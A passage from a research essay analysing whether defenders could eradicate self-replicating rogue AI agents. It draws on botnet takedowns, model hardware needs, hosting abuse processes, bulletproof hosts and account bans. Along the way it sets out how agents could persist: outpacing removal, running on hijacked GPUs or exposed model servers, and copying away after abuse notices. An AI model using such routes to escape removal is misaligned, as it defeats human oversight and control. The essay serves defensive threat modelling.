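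But operators who remain free do not always return. Nobody is known to have gone to prison for Rustock or Coreflood, and neither botnet came back. Of the 48 attack-for-hire sites, 23 stayed closed although police had arrested only seven people, so most of their operators probably chose to stop. One wrote the day after the seizures that the income was risky and unsustainable, and another was soon looking for freelance programming work. Arrests do not always end a botnet, either. Two arrests in Ukraine did not stop Emotet, presumably because police missed its key members.

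A botnet that has lost its servers seems to recover only if an operator is free and willing to rebuild it. The obvious motive is money. ZeroFox expects disrupted groups to reorganise as long as doing so is profitable. Similarly, newcomers took over in the attack-for-hire market when established operators left. Arresting every operator of a profitable service may therefore only create an opening for others.

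Access to the code does little to explain why some botnets return and others do not, because defenders can almost never take it away. An operator can keep a copy on any disk, and one who gave up offered the source code for sale. There is less evidence about recruitment. A new version of Danabot shows that somebody with the code was working on it, but not whether it was the old team.

It is also hard to tell how much arrests achieve by themselves. Arrests require local authorities to cooperate, and operations that identify suspects have usually also had more time and staff. DNSChanger might have stayed down without the six arrests. To find out how much arrests matter, researchers could compare takedowns of similar networks with similar losses of servers and software, some with arrests of the leading operators and some without, though there may not yet be enough cases.

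Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's federal police, told reporters that anyone who rebuilds after a takedown "leaves new leads that we will pursue". Pursuing such leads worked with StealC's servers, though it had not yet led to an arrest. Repeated takedowns could therefore wear operators down even when each one is temporary.

### When the agents are their own operators

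The operators of 23 attack-for-hire sites gave up, probably in large part because they feared arrest. As Rohlf noted, the threat of arrest is unlikely to work on an AI agent. Investigators who followed new leads from a rebuilt network would also find another server, not a person whose arrest would end the operation.

On the other hand, technical measures can't remove a botnet's operator. If defenders deleted every bot and seized every server, the operator would still have the code and the skill to start again. In the earlier model, the operator is like a copy in a safe place where the removal rate is close to zero. A population of agents has no such operator, so if defenders removed every copy, nobody would have the job of rebuilding it.

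After a takedown, somebody could still start a new population of rogue agents from the same open-weight model, but they would have less reason to than botnet operators, who rebuild because they make money from the botnet. A rogue agent keeps what it earns, so the people most likely to relaunch one would be pranksters, ideologues or criminals who expected to stay in control.

The difficulty is in removing every copy. A surviving bot cannot register a domain name or write a new version of itself, but a surviving agent that can do those things could act as an operator and rebuild the network. Suppose defenders remove 99% of 1,000 agents in one sweep, leaving ten. As in the earlier example, each survivor makes a new copy every ten days on average, and copies last 20 days. If copying and removal happen at random at those rates, a single survivor and all its descendants have a 50% chance of dying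 out, and the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on what defenders do after the sweep. If they could cut the survivors' average life to 11 days, the chance that all ten lines die out would rise to 39%, and below the ten-day threshold it would be 100%. Endgame's record is not reassuring, because its big actions come months apart. The continuous Dutch watch for StealC servers is closer to what defenders would need, but they would have to find agents faster than the agents could copy themselves.

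Taking away income would probably hurt agents more than it would hurt human operators. Danabot's operators could afford to do nothing for six months, perhaps because they had savings, ordinary jobs or income from other crimes. An agent on a rented server has to keep paying for the server while it waits, so a frozen wallet could end it within a billing period. An agent on a hijacked machine doesn't have this problem. An agent could also avoid it by storing a copy of itself and shutting down, but a timer or another running agent would then have to restart the copy if there were no operator to do it.

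## What hardware AI agents need and botnets lack

An agent on a hijacked machine avoids hosting fees, but the machine must be able to run the agent's model. Hardly any of the devices in today's largest botnets could run a capable model. How much that helps defenders depends on how large a model an agent needs to persist.

### The size of a leading open-weight model

A model's weights have to be in fast memory while it runs, preferably the memory of a graphics processor. Their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, which take up 2 terabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The four-bit version described in Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is about 75% smaller, or about 500 gigabytes. Holding the weights takes seven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, not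 counting the working memory the model needs for its task. Copying them at 100 megabits a second takes about 11 hours.

Kimi K2's successor, K3, is nearly three times as large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses four-bit weights, according to Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*. At exactly four bits per parameter it would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The difference is partly because Moonshot left some parts uncompressed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The weights alone fill 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each and take about 35 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second.

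K3 was close to the best commercial models when its weights came out in July 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that it ranked third in an independent evaluator's tests, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot has since released the weights of a newer model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the newer model the largest open model in the world, so K3's figures are probably not too high for late 2026. They are still well below the 5 terabytes that Greenblatt guessed in 2024 for a future leading model.

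Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3, which would cost about $46,000 a month at the hourly rate of $1 per processor in Segerie's example. That recommendation suits a company serving many customers at once, and an agent could manage with fewer processors. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version compressed to about 2.5 bits per parameter, which fits on one server with eight H200 data-centre processors. Compression this severe usually causes some loss of accuracy.

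| What the agent has to copy | Size | 80-gigabyte processors needed for the weights | Time to copy at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 terabytes | 20 | 35 hours |
| A trillion-parameter model at four bits | 500 gigabytes | 7 | 11 hours |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 54 gigabytes | 1 | 72 minutes |
| The same model at four bits | 13.5 gigabytes | 1, mostly empty | 18 minutes |
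| The text files of an API-dependent agent | 50 kilobytes | None | Under a hundredth of a second |

Copying time is less of a limit for agents that run an open-weight model, because each new machine can download the weights from a public site instead of from an existing copy of the agent. A rented server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could download K3 in about 21 minutes. Slow copying matters mainly for agents that spread between homes and small offices, or that run a stolen, unpublished model.

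### What large botnets are made of

The large botnets of 2025 and 2026 consist mostly of cheap household devices, such as the routers and cameras in the four botnets that police disrupted in March 2026. One of the four, Kimwolf, specialised in television boxes, which are small Android computers that stream programmes to a television. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security team QiAnXin XLab, which took over one of the botnet's domain names, estimates that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices by December 2025. XLab attributes Kimwolf to the group behind Aisuru, another of the four.

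Botnet hardware is getting better. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) describes a shift from routers and cameras to televisions and set-top boxes, which have more processing power and are still poorly protected. In the autumn of 2026, Google and its partners disabled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), the manufacturer, Videostrong, had deliberately built the malicious software into its products and sold access to criminals. Google also acted against those criminals' servers, and expects this to cut them off from at least 10 million more devices. Krebs's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the same software was also in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs.

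None of this equipment has much memory. The X96Q, one of the models on XLab's list of Kimwolf's victims, has 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory and 8 to 16 gigabytes of storage, according to CNX Software's *X96Q Android 10 TV Box Shows Up with Allwinner H313*. AndroidPCtv tested the larger version and found 1 gigabyte of memory and 9 gigabytes of storage free. Even the compressed 27-billion-parameter model would not fit in the box's built-in storage, let alone its memory. An older box that Videostrong supplied for review had 3 gigabytes of memory, according to CNX Software's *Mecool KIII Pro Hybrid Android STB Review*.

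The connections are modest too. XLab thinks Kimwolf could direct close to 30 terabits a second at a target, which averages about 17 megabits a second across 1.8 million devices. At that speed, one device would need more than eight days to send K3 to another machine.

A botnet like this is useful for tasks that need little computing. ThaiCERT reports that more than 96% of the commands sent to Kimwolf's devices were instructions to relay other people's traffic. An agent could hire such relays to make its requests seem to come from ordinary homes, but it would have to run its model elsewhere.

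### Why pooling the devices fails

A big botnet has plenty of memory in total. With 1 gigabyte free on each of its 1.8 million boxes, Kimwolf could have stored more than 1,100 copies of K3. The difficulty is dividing the model among so many small devices.

A language model is a stack of layers, and it produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Each token has to pass through the layers in order, and the model can't start on the next token until it has finished the last. If every device holds one slice of the stack, the devices have to take turns:

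seconds per token ≈ (size of model ÷ memory per device) × delay per step

Suppose each device contributes 2 gigabytes and a step takes 50 milliseconds, a reasonable figure for messages between homes some distance apart. A 500-gigabyte model then needs 250 devices and takes 12.5 seconds to produce each token, while commercial services typically produce tens of tokens a second. An agent that uses 2,000 tokens to work out its next action would wait about seven hours.

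| Device | Memory used on each | 500-gigabyte model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television box, using all its memory | 2 gigabytes | 250 devices, 12.5 seconds per token | 780 devices, 39 seconds |
| Television box, using only free memory | 1 gigabyte | 500 devices, 25 seconds | 1,560 devices, 78 seconds |
| Gaming computer with a large graphics card | 24 gigabytes | 21 devices, about 1 second | 65 devices, 3.3 seconds |
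| Data-centre processors at separate sites | 80 gigabytes | 7 devices, 0.35 seconds | 20 devices, 1 second |

These times leave out the calculations, which would be slow on a television box. Faster connections would hardly help, because most of the 50 milliseconds is delay that extra bandwidth does not remove. For each token, K3's layers pass a list of 7,168 numbers from one to the next. At two bytes each, that is about 14 kilobytes, which even a 17-megabit connection can send in 7 milliseconds.

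Running parts of each layer on different devices at the same time would help more. K3 divides all but one of its layers into 896 "experts", and each token uses only 16 of them, which can run in parallel. Each layer would then take two steps, one to send the token to the experts and one to collect the results. K3 has 93 layers, so a token would take about nine seconds however many boxes shared the work. The agent could also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and have K3 check them together, which might make the pool a few times faster.

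Devices would also drop out of the pool. XLab points out that people switch their television boxes off at night and while they are away. Mozi's bots lasted about 49 hours on average. At that rate, a pool of 250 devices would lose one every 12 minutes and produce fewer than 60 tokens between losses. Sending a replacement its 2-gigabyte slice of the model would take about 16 minutes at 17 megabits a second, so the pool would break down faster than it could be repaired unless it kept spare copies of every slice on other boxes.

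The strongest reply is that a slow pool can serve many agents at once. While one device works on an agent's token, the others can work on tokens for other agents, so a pool of 250 might produce 20 tokens a second in total. Each agent would still get only about 7,000 tokens a day, which might be enough to run a slow email fraud but would be too few to react when somebody starts shutting down machines.

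### What pooling over the internet has achieved

Researchers have run large models over the internet, but on much better hardware than a botnet's. The best-known system is Petals, released in 2022. Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and the system finds a route through whichever machines are online. Its developers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second on consumer graphics cards. They later reported up to six tokens a second for a model with 70 billion parameters.

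Petals can do this because a graphics card holds many layers, so each token passes between machines only a few times. It also keeps working when volunteers leave without warning. Later projects that pool home computers have mostly used graphics cards and Apple machines with a lot of memory. Nobody appears to have run a leading model at a useful speed on hardware like a TV box.

A network of hijacked gaming computers is therefore the better comparison for rogue agents. Sixty-five such computers, each with a 24-gigabyte card, could hold K3 and produce a token every 3.3 seconds, or about 26,000 a day. At Mozi's rate of loss, one would drop out every 45 minutes. The pool would be slow and hard to keep running, but it might still work. Defenders could stop it by removing a few machines that held the only copies of some layers.

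### Ways around the shortage

An agent that can manage with a smaller model doesn't need a pool. The smallest model that replicated in the tests by Air and colleagues needs one data-centre processor at full precision. Compressed to four bits, it would fit on a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory, but it might lose some of the skill it needs. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues used a model that ran on a single graphics card, and its copies on weaker devices sent their requests to infected machines that had a graphics card.

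Steam, the online game shop, had more than 130 million monthly users in 2021, and a few percent of the computers in its voluntary hardware surveys have had a card with 24 gigabytes or more. That suggests a few million such cards are in private hands, and 16-gigabyte cards are even more common. No exact count exists, and this estimate is rough because gamers who answer a survey aren't a random sample and many professional machines never run Steam. But it is enough to show that a shortage of suitable machines would not by itself keep a population of small-model agents below a million.

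An agent that can tolerate slow output could even run K3 on one home computer. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters per token, or roughly 52 gigabytes at four bits each. The computer could store the whole model on a large disk and read in the parts it needs. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take around seven seconds. That is faster than 250 television boxes working together on a model a third of the size, and only one machine has to stay online.

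An agent could also use other people's model servers. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 internet addresses where Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in an office, was open to anyone. An agent could send requests to such a server without having an account or installing anything. But many of these servers run fairly small models, and they become unavailable when their owners switch them off or notice that they are exposed, so an agent relying on them would need to keep finding new ones.

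API-dependent agents avoid the hardware problem almost completely. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that even an agent with a long history carries only about a megabyte of text, less than a millionth the size of a typical large model's weights. Such an agent can run on the free tier of a hosting service. It is also hard to notice, because from outside it looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model.

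Open weights help API-dependent agents as well as self-hosted ones, because any company with enough processors can sell access to K3. Ollama already offers it through its own cloud service, according to iGeeksBlog. An agent that loses its account with one seller can buy access to the same model from another, without having to adjust to a new one. Moonshot's price for K3 is a third of what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua.

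### How scarce hardware affects removal

In the earlier model of copying and removal, a shortage of suitable machines lowers the capacity, which makes the population smaller but can't eradicate it. Scarce hardware would help eradicate the population only if it also slowed copying or sped up removal.

The need for powerful hardware probably slows copying. Suppose an agent breaks into 100 machines a day, chosen at random, and one in 1,000 can run its model. It then makes a new copy every ten days, as in the earlier examples, and defenders have to cut the average copy's life below ten days. If only one machine in 10,000 is suitable, a new copy takes 100 days, and defenders only have to keep the average life below that. This advantage shrinks if the agent can tell which machines have good processors before it attacks them.

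Scarcity should also make removal faster. The owner of an infected television box loses some bandwidth and may never notice. A model running on a gaming computer takes up most of the graphics card, so games stutter and the fan runs all night. A company that has bought a server with eight data-centre processors normally wants to use them, and its staff would see that someone else was using them. But owners aren't always quick to notice. Cryptocurrency mining also keeps processors busy, and criminals have run miners on other people's servers for months at a time.

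None of this applies to a rented server, because its owner is being paid and has no loss to notice. Removing an agent from a rented server depends on how quickly the hosting company acts on abuse.

If agents need a model as large as K3, defenders have far fewer places to search. Most of the suitable machines are in data centres, whose operators know their customers' names or at least their payment details. Agents could get by with fewer processors by sharing one installation, since 64 processors can serve many agents at once. But the agents would then all depend on that installation, much as bots depend on a command server, and defenders who found it could stop every agent that had no other model to use. To avoid that risk, each group of agents would need its own installation, which would be difficult to get because of the hardware shortage.

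Agents that run on small models can spread across more machines, but they are less capable. An agent running a 27-billion-parameter model would face defenders using the best systems available. It might survive in places nobody watches closely but lose wherever defenders tried to remove it.

### The trend that would settle it

The largest open models are growing fast. K2 had a trillion parameters in July 2025, and K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. If agents needed the best available model to survive, their hardware shortage would be getting worse, and Ngo's expectation that they would fall behind the leading companies would look right.

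Survival may take much less than that. The key figure is the memory needed by the smallest model that can keep a population going against the defenders of its day. The smallest model known to replicate takes up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits, and a typical infected television box has about 1 gigabyte free. The memory needed for that level of skill would have to halve almost four times for such a model to fit. That would take about four years if it halved every year, or about two if it halved every six months. Boxes with more memory could host such a model sooner.

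The model that replicated faced no defenders, and surviving will take more skill as defenders use better AI. The model size needed to survive could therefore stay the same or even grow, even as small models improve. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment every year on a closed network, with models of several sizes and defenders who use current tools. They would record the smallest model whose copies are still running after a month. If that size falls towards 1 gigabyte, a botnet like XCPE would provide more than a million hosts whose owners are unlikely to notice anything. If it stays in the hundreds of gigabytes, defenders can concentrate on data centres and the companies that sell access to models.

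## How quickly hosting companies find and remove abuse, and where they do not

An AI agent on a rented server keeps running until it stops paying or the hosting company shuts it off. Hosting companies largely decide for themselves how hard to look for abuse. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a survey of how abuse reports work, treats the whole system as voluntary. Some companies suspend abusers within hours, while others sell hosting on the promise that they won't act against abuse.

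### What an abuse team does

A case begins when the hosting company's monitoring detects a possible sign of abuse, such as a flood of outgoing traffic or a login from an unusual country, or when the company receives an outside report. These reports come from victims, security companies, police and automated systems, mostly by email. The abuse team checks whether the report is true and works out which customer was using the IP address at the time. It can then send the customer a notice with a deadline, suspend the server if nothing changes, and end the contract if the abuse continues. A customer who objects, or who has fixed the problem, may get the server back.

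Abuse teams receive more reports than they can handle, so they rank them. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) reproduces an industry group's ranking. Child sexual abuse material comes first, followed by botnet command servers and flooding attacks, then malware and phishing, then spam. Port scanning (probing other machines for a way in) is near the bottom. The list has no entry for an AI agent that copies itself. Reports that such an agent was scanning for new victims would rank low, and reports that it was doing paid freelance work would not fit any category.

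### How soon cloud companies notice stolen accounts

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is the existing crime most like running a self-hosted agent in the cloud, because both keep powerful processors busy for long periods. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which criminals used stolen credentials to log in to customers' Amazon cloud accounts. Their miners were running within 10 minutes. They set up groups that could each grow to 999 machines, and some groups used the kind of graphics processors that run AI models.

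Amazon alerted customers after its monitoring picked up logins from unusual places, commands those customers did not normally use, and connections to known mining services. It did not publish how long the miners had been running before the alerts or how long customers took to delete them, so the 10 minutes measures only the criminals' speed. The criminals had also switched on a setting that blocks deletion, which customers had to switch off before they could delete the miners.

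An agent in a stolen account would probably set off the first two alarms but would have no reason to contact a mining service. It could also be much less conspicuous than an intruder running hundreds of machines, since one processor at $1 an hour adds about $730 to a monthly bill, which a large company might overlook.

### What makes a report work

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) tested whether outside reports speed up removal. Using two months of public reports about websites that spread malware, Vasek and Moore sent detailed notices about some sites, minimal notices about others, and none about the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without one. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Minimal notices worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source did not help.

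Most of the benefit of a detailed notice came on the first day, so recipients who acted on it seem to have mostly done so immediately. After that, the number of infected sites fell by about 4% a day with a detailed notice and 3% a day without one.

*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects cleanup. The researchers randomly assigned 486 websites that the Asprox botnet had broken into to a group without reports or to one of three senders: an unknown individual with a free email address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, a non-profit organisation that fights malware. All three senders sent the same detailed report to site owners and hosting companies. Asprox changed its methods during the experiment, so the researchers analysed two waves separately.

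| Sender | First wave: clean after 16 days | Second wave: clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% of 17 sites | 26% of 229 sites |
| Unknown individual | 70% of 23 | 49% of 57 |
| University | 65% of 17 | 44% of 61 |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 | 48% of 62 |

Reports helped in both waves, but the differences between senders were not statistically significant. The first wave was too small to rule out an advantage for StopBadware. In the second, reports from the unknown individual worked as well as those from any other sender.

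Fewer sites recovered in the second wave, probably because the infection was harder for hosting companies to see. This could be a serious problem with API-dependent agents, which look like ordinary web applications from outside. Even if a report about one were detailed and correct, the abuse team might be unable to confirm it without looking inside the customer's server.

### A host that ignored most reports

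Bijmans and colleagues had access to the internal records of a Dutch hosting company with a long-standing reputation for abuse. Dutch investigators had copied the records in a raid in September 2020. Over nine years, the company received 1.3 million abuse reports and notified the customer about only 2.6% of them. Most of the reports were about copyright. Excluding those, it notified the customer about 9.7%.

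| Type of abuse | Reports | Led to a notice | Median time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 9,247 | 45.6% | Almost immediate |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Command servers and flooding attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 28 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

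This company's response depended heavily on who sent the report. It issued a notice for 84% of the reports about botnets and flooding attacks from Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses for others to block, but rarely for automated reports from ordinary victims' servers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Çetin and colleagues, because none of the senders in their study could harm a hosting company. Spamhaus could, and it had once listed the Dutch company's entire network, which stopped thousands of customers from sending email. The company also responded to Level 3, a network that carried its traffic and could have disconnected it. It seems to have cared more about leverage than reputation, although Spamhaus's reports may also have been more reliable.

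In the earlier model of copying and removal, suppose a copy attracts one report a week and the host acts on 11% of reports. It takes about nine reports on average to get a response, so the copy lasts about nine weeks. If the host acts on 84%, the copy lasts a little over eight days on average, just under the ten-day threshold in the earlier examples. This calculation assumes that each report is equally likely to succeed, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. But the company had mail folders for reports it ignored by default, so a reporter who failed once would probably fail again.

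Notifying a customer also doesn't guarantee that the abuse will be removed. The company gave customers between 6 and 24 hours to fix a problem, depending on the type of abuse. But the researchers found only four customers whose contracts it had ended, all because of flooding attacks, which slowed down the company's own network. One reseller remained a customer despite receiving more than 18,000 reports. When the company shut off another reseller's servers, the reseller complained that it had never received the reports, and business soon resumed.

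If the customer is a rogue agent, the notice goes to the agent, which could copy itself elsewhere before the cleanup deadline. This is another reason to quarantine a suspected agent's server before investigating.

One company's records can't show how common such behaviour is, and it is hard to judge from outside. Bijmans and colleagues compared the company with three other hosts with bad reputations and three with good ones. Several supposed warning signs, such as splitting a network into many small blocks of addresses, were just as common among the hosts with good reputations. The company was still in business in 2025, five years after the raid.

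### Bulletproof hosting as a business

The Dutch company made little effort to stop abuse, but Bijmans and colleagues found no clear sign that the company intended to enable it. The hosting company MaxiDed enabled abuse deliberately. Dutch and Thai police shut MaxiDed down in May 2018, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of its records.

MaxiDed ran an online marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers they rented from ordinary hosting companies. It had no network of its own and took 20% of each sale. Each offer listed the kinds of abuse it allowed. Customers paid in advance and lost the money if the server's real owner shut it down early.

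Hosting companies charged modestly more to allow abuse. A typical dedicated server cost $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, a markup of 54%. The markup for a virtual server, a share of a larger machine, was 40%. Companies charged about 3.5 times as much for servers where they allowed the riskiest activity as for those where they allowed none.

About 6,800 customers bought something from MaxiDed, and two-thirds of them bought at least one server that allowed abuse. Only a fifth of the offers for such servers were ever bought, so supply far exceeded demand. MaxiDed's revenue totaled $3.4 million. After paying merchants and suppliers, it had about $280,000 left to cover seven years of wages and offices. It lost money in 2017 and 2018, partly because its owners also ran a file-sharing service on its servers, and that service owed MaxiDed about $400,000. The file-sharing service earned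 the owners far more than the hosting did.

MaxiDed's margins were so thin that higher costs might have closed it. But cutting off its supply of servers would have been difficult, because they came from 394 legitimate companies. Fifteen of these companies hosted half of the abuse-friendly servers that MaxiDed sold, and the merchants could have replaced those fifteen with others among the 394. The suppliers often had no way of knowing that they were supplying MaxiDed. In a sample of servers at reputable suppliers, 76% had no public record of a reseller, so any abuse appeared to come from the supplier's own customers.

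The suppliers' abuse teams ended between 15% and 23% of the rentals early, depending on the level of risk. In the riskiest group, they ended 19% early, and a typical rental lasted 31 days. This implies a removal rate of roughly 0.7% a day, or a mean survival of about five months. The estimate is rough because rental periods varied and some customers may never have done anything abusive. An agent that makes a copy every ten days would still multiply easily despite removals at that rate. These servers were in ordinary data centres, so they were safe because ordinary companies didn't notice the abuse or didn't act on it.

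### When a host loses its connections

In November 2008 two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose machines controlled several of the biggest spam botnets. The journalist Brian Krebs had shown them evidence of what the company hosted. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, but returned to its earlier level by about March 2009. The computers in the botnets remained infected, and those in one of the largest networks, Srizbi, were programmed to look for new domain names if they lost their command servers. A security company registered those names for about two weeks but stopped because of the cost. The operators then registered the next ones and regained control.

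McColo depended on a few carriers in a country where it had received negative press coverage. Later hosts are harder to isolate, and governments have turned to sanctions, which forbid companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with the sanctioned hosts.

| Host | Action in 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | American, British and Australian sanctions in February | Dutch police took 127 servers offline the same week |
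| Stark Industries | EU sanctions in May | It had already begun moving its network to other companies, and continued under a new name |
| Aeza | American sanctions in July | It moved addresses to a British company within weeks; the United States sanctioned that company in November |
| Media Land | American, British and Australian sanctions in November | American prosecutors unsealed charges in July 2026 |

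Stark and Aeza kept operating because a hosting company can transfer its blocks of internet addresses to a new company on paper while the machines and customers stay where they are. Sanctions still make operating harder, since each move takes work and some suppliers and payment companies stop dealing with the company. Sanctions are more effective when police can also reach the machines, as they could with Zservers in Amsterdam.

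Charges against the owners of bulletproof hosting companies often don't lead to arrests if the owners live in Russia. Sizov (2026) considers arrests unlikely for this reason in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*, a Ukrainian news report on the Media Land case. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports more than $62 million in losses from attacks that used the accused hosts.

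In October 2026 American authorities seized the website of Virtualine, another Russian-speaking host. It had ignored notices from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). It had also traded under at least five other names. For customers who were the subject of an official police request, it advertised a protection plan under which it would move them to an unconnected shell company and then switch their server back on.

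*Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the criminal payments to bulletproof hosts that the analysis firm TRM Labs traced in 2026. The operators of StealC, the password-stealing program that returned after its June takedown, were among those who paid it. TRM cautions that losing a website makes a host harder to find but doesn't prove that its operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers.

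### Would such hosts rent out AI hardware?

None of these hosts is known for renting out data-centre graphics processors in quantity, and they may have good economic reasons not to. MaxiDed took in an average of about $38,000 a month, less than the roughly $46,000 it would cost to rent the processors recommended for Kimi K3. A single server with eight such processors can cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, so a host would lose much more if police seized a few of them than if they seized 127 ordinary servers.

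A reseller on MaxiDed's model wouldn't have to own any processors, because its merchants could rent them from legitimate companies and re-rent them at a markup. MaxiDed's customers typically paid a 54% markup for a dedicated server. At that rate, a processor that normally costs $1 an hour would cost $1.54, or about $1,100 a month. An agent running a small model needs only one processor. If it could earn $1,100 a month, the markup wouldn't stop it from running, although it would slow its growth.

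A legitimate company that rents out a large installation, such as 64 linked processors, usually knows its customer and may have negotiated the contract in person. It also has few enough customers of that size to ask each one what the machines are for. To keep the most capable agents off rented hardware, defenders would therefore need cooperation from far fewer companies than the 394 that supplied MaxiDed.

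An agent may not need a criminal host. Bulletproof hosting is useful to customers who attract complaints, but an agent that does legal work and pays on time may attract none, and could use an ordinary host at the ordinary price.

### The customer who pays and breaks no law

Suppose a hosting company learns that one of its customers is an AI agent with no owner. The agent pays its bills, harms nobody and runs an open-weight model whose licence allows this. Could the company lawfully switch it off?

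A hosting company could probably remove a rogue AI agent in most cases, even if it had committed no crime. Hosting contracts usually let the company suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and often let it end the contract without cause after giving notice. Software is not a legal person and can't sign a contract, so the agent must have opened the account under a false name, in somebody else's name or through a company. Using a false name would normally be a breach in itself. Hosting companies have also dropped customers who committed no crime. Squire's *Bad Gateway* examines how hosting and similar services have been withdrawn from extremist websites, many of which publish material that is legal in the United States.

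Governments can also order companies to cut someone off without charging that person with a crime. After the United States put Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, on its sanctions list, her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email all stopped working (Whittaker 2026, *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*). A list of accounts linked to rogue agents could cut them off in the same way, but existing sanctions laws are aimed at people and organisations, and an agent with no known name would be hard to list.

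Prost's case is also a good argument for caution. A power to cut off customers who have done nothing illegal can be turned against people whom a government dislikes. A host acting in good faith could also easily make mistakes. Many lawful businesses run software that nobody looks at for months, and an abuse team that mistook such software for a rogue agent might shut down a clinic's booking system and owe the clinic damages. To be sure that an agent had no owner, the team would have to search the customer's server or demand identity documents, and honest customers have reason to object to both.

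The agent might also rent its hosting through a company. Some legal scholars have argued that an American limited liability company could, with the right paperwork, continue with no human members at all. Others doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, the host's customer would be a legal person that could enforce its contract and sue. The host could still decline to renew, but it would have to follow the notice period, which would give the agent time to move to another host.

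The arguments for a host's right to refuse service seem stronger to me than those against, but that right doesn't oblige a host to act. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to have a procedure for notices about illegal content, and a peaceful agent's existence isn't illegal content. Without a duty, the decision depends on the host's interests, and an agent that pays and causes no complaints is a good customer. The Dutch company acted when somebody threatened its business. Payment companies, carriers and blocklist operators could apply the same kind of pressure over rogue agents, but somebody would first have to find the agents and care enough to report them.

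A law could change this by requiring a named person to answer for every account that runs an agent. Running an agent without one would then be a violation in itself, so the host would not need to prove any harm. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a narrower rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. An agent could try to get around such a rule by paying someone to lend it a name, but police would then have a person to question, which they otherwise would not.

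## What mass account bans achieve

An API-dependent agent stops working when it loses its last account with a model company. A spammer who loses every account can buy more, but an agent without a model can't plan or sign up for anything, so it has to arrange replacements while at least one account still works.

A self-hosted agent can run its model without an account, but it will probably need several accounts to support itself. Most websites require an email address to register. Earning money on freelance sites, shops and exchanges requires an account, and so does renting a server. An agent that hijacks machines to run on and steals cryptocurrency needs the fewest accounts.

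Most of the evidence on mass bans comes from social networks, which have closed fake accounts by the billion.

### A billion removals and a steady share

Facebook took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2025, according to *Report March 2026* (2026) by its owner, Meta. Meta estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of the site's daily users. The table adds figures for the first half of 2025 from an earlier Meta report.

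| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Meta switched from counting monthly users to counting daily users halfway through the year, which may explain some of the rise from 3% to 5%. Either way, removing a billion accounts in a quarter did not reduce the remaining share.

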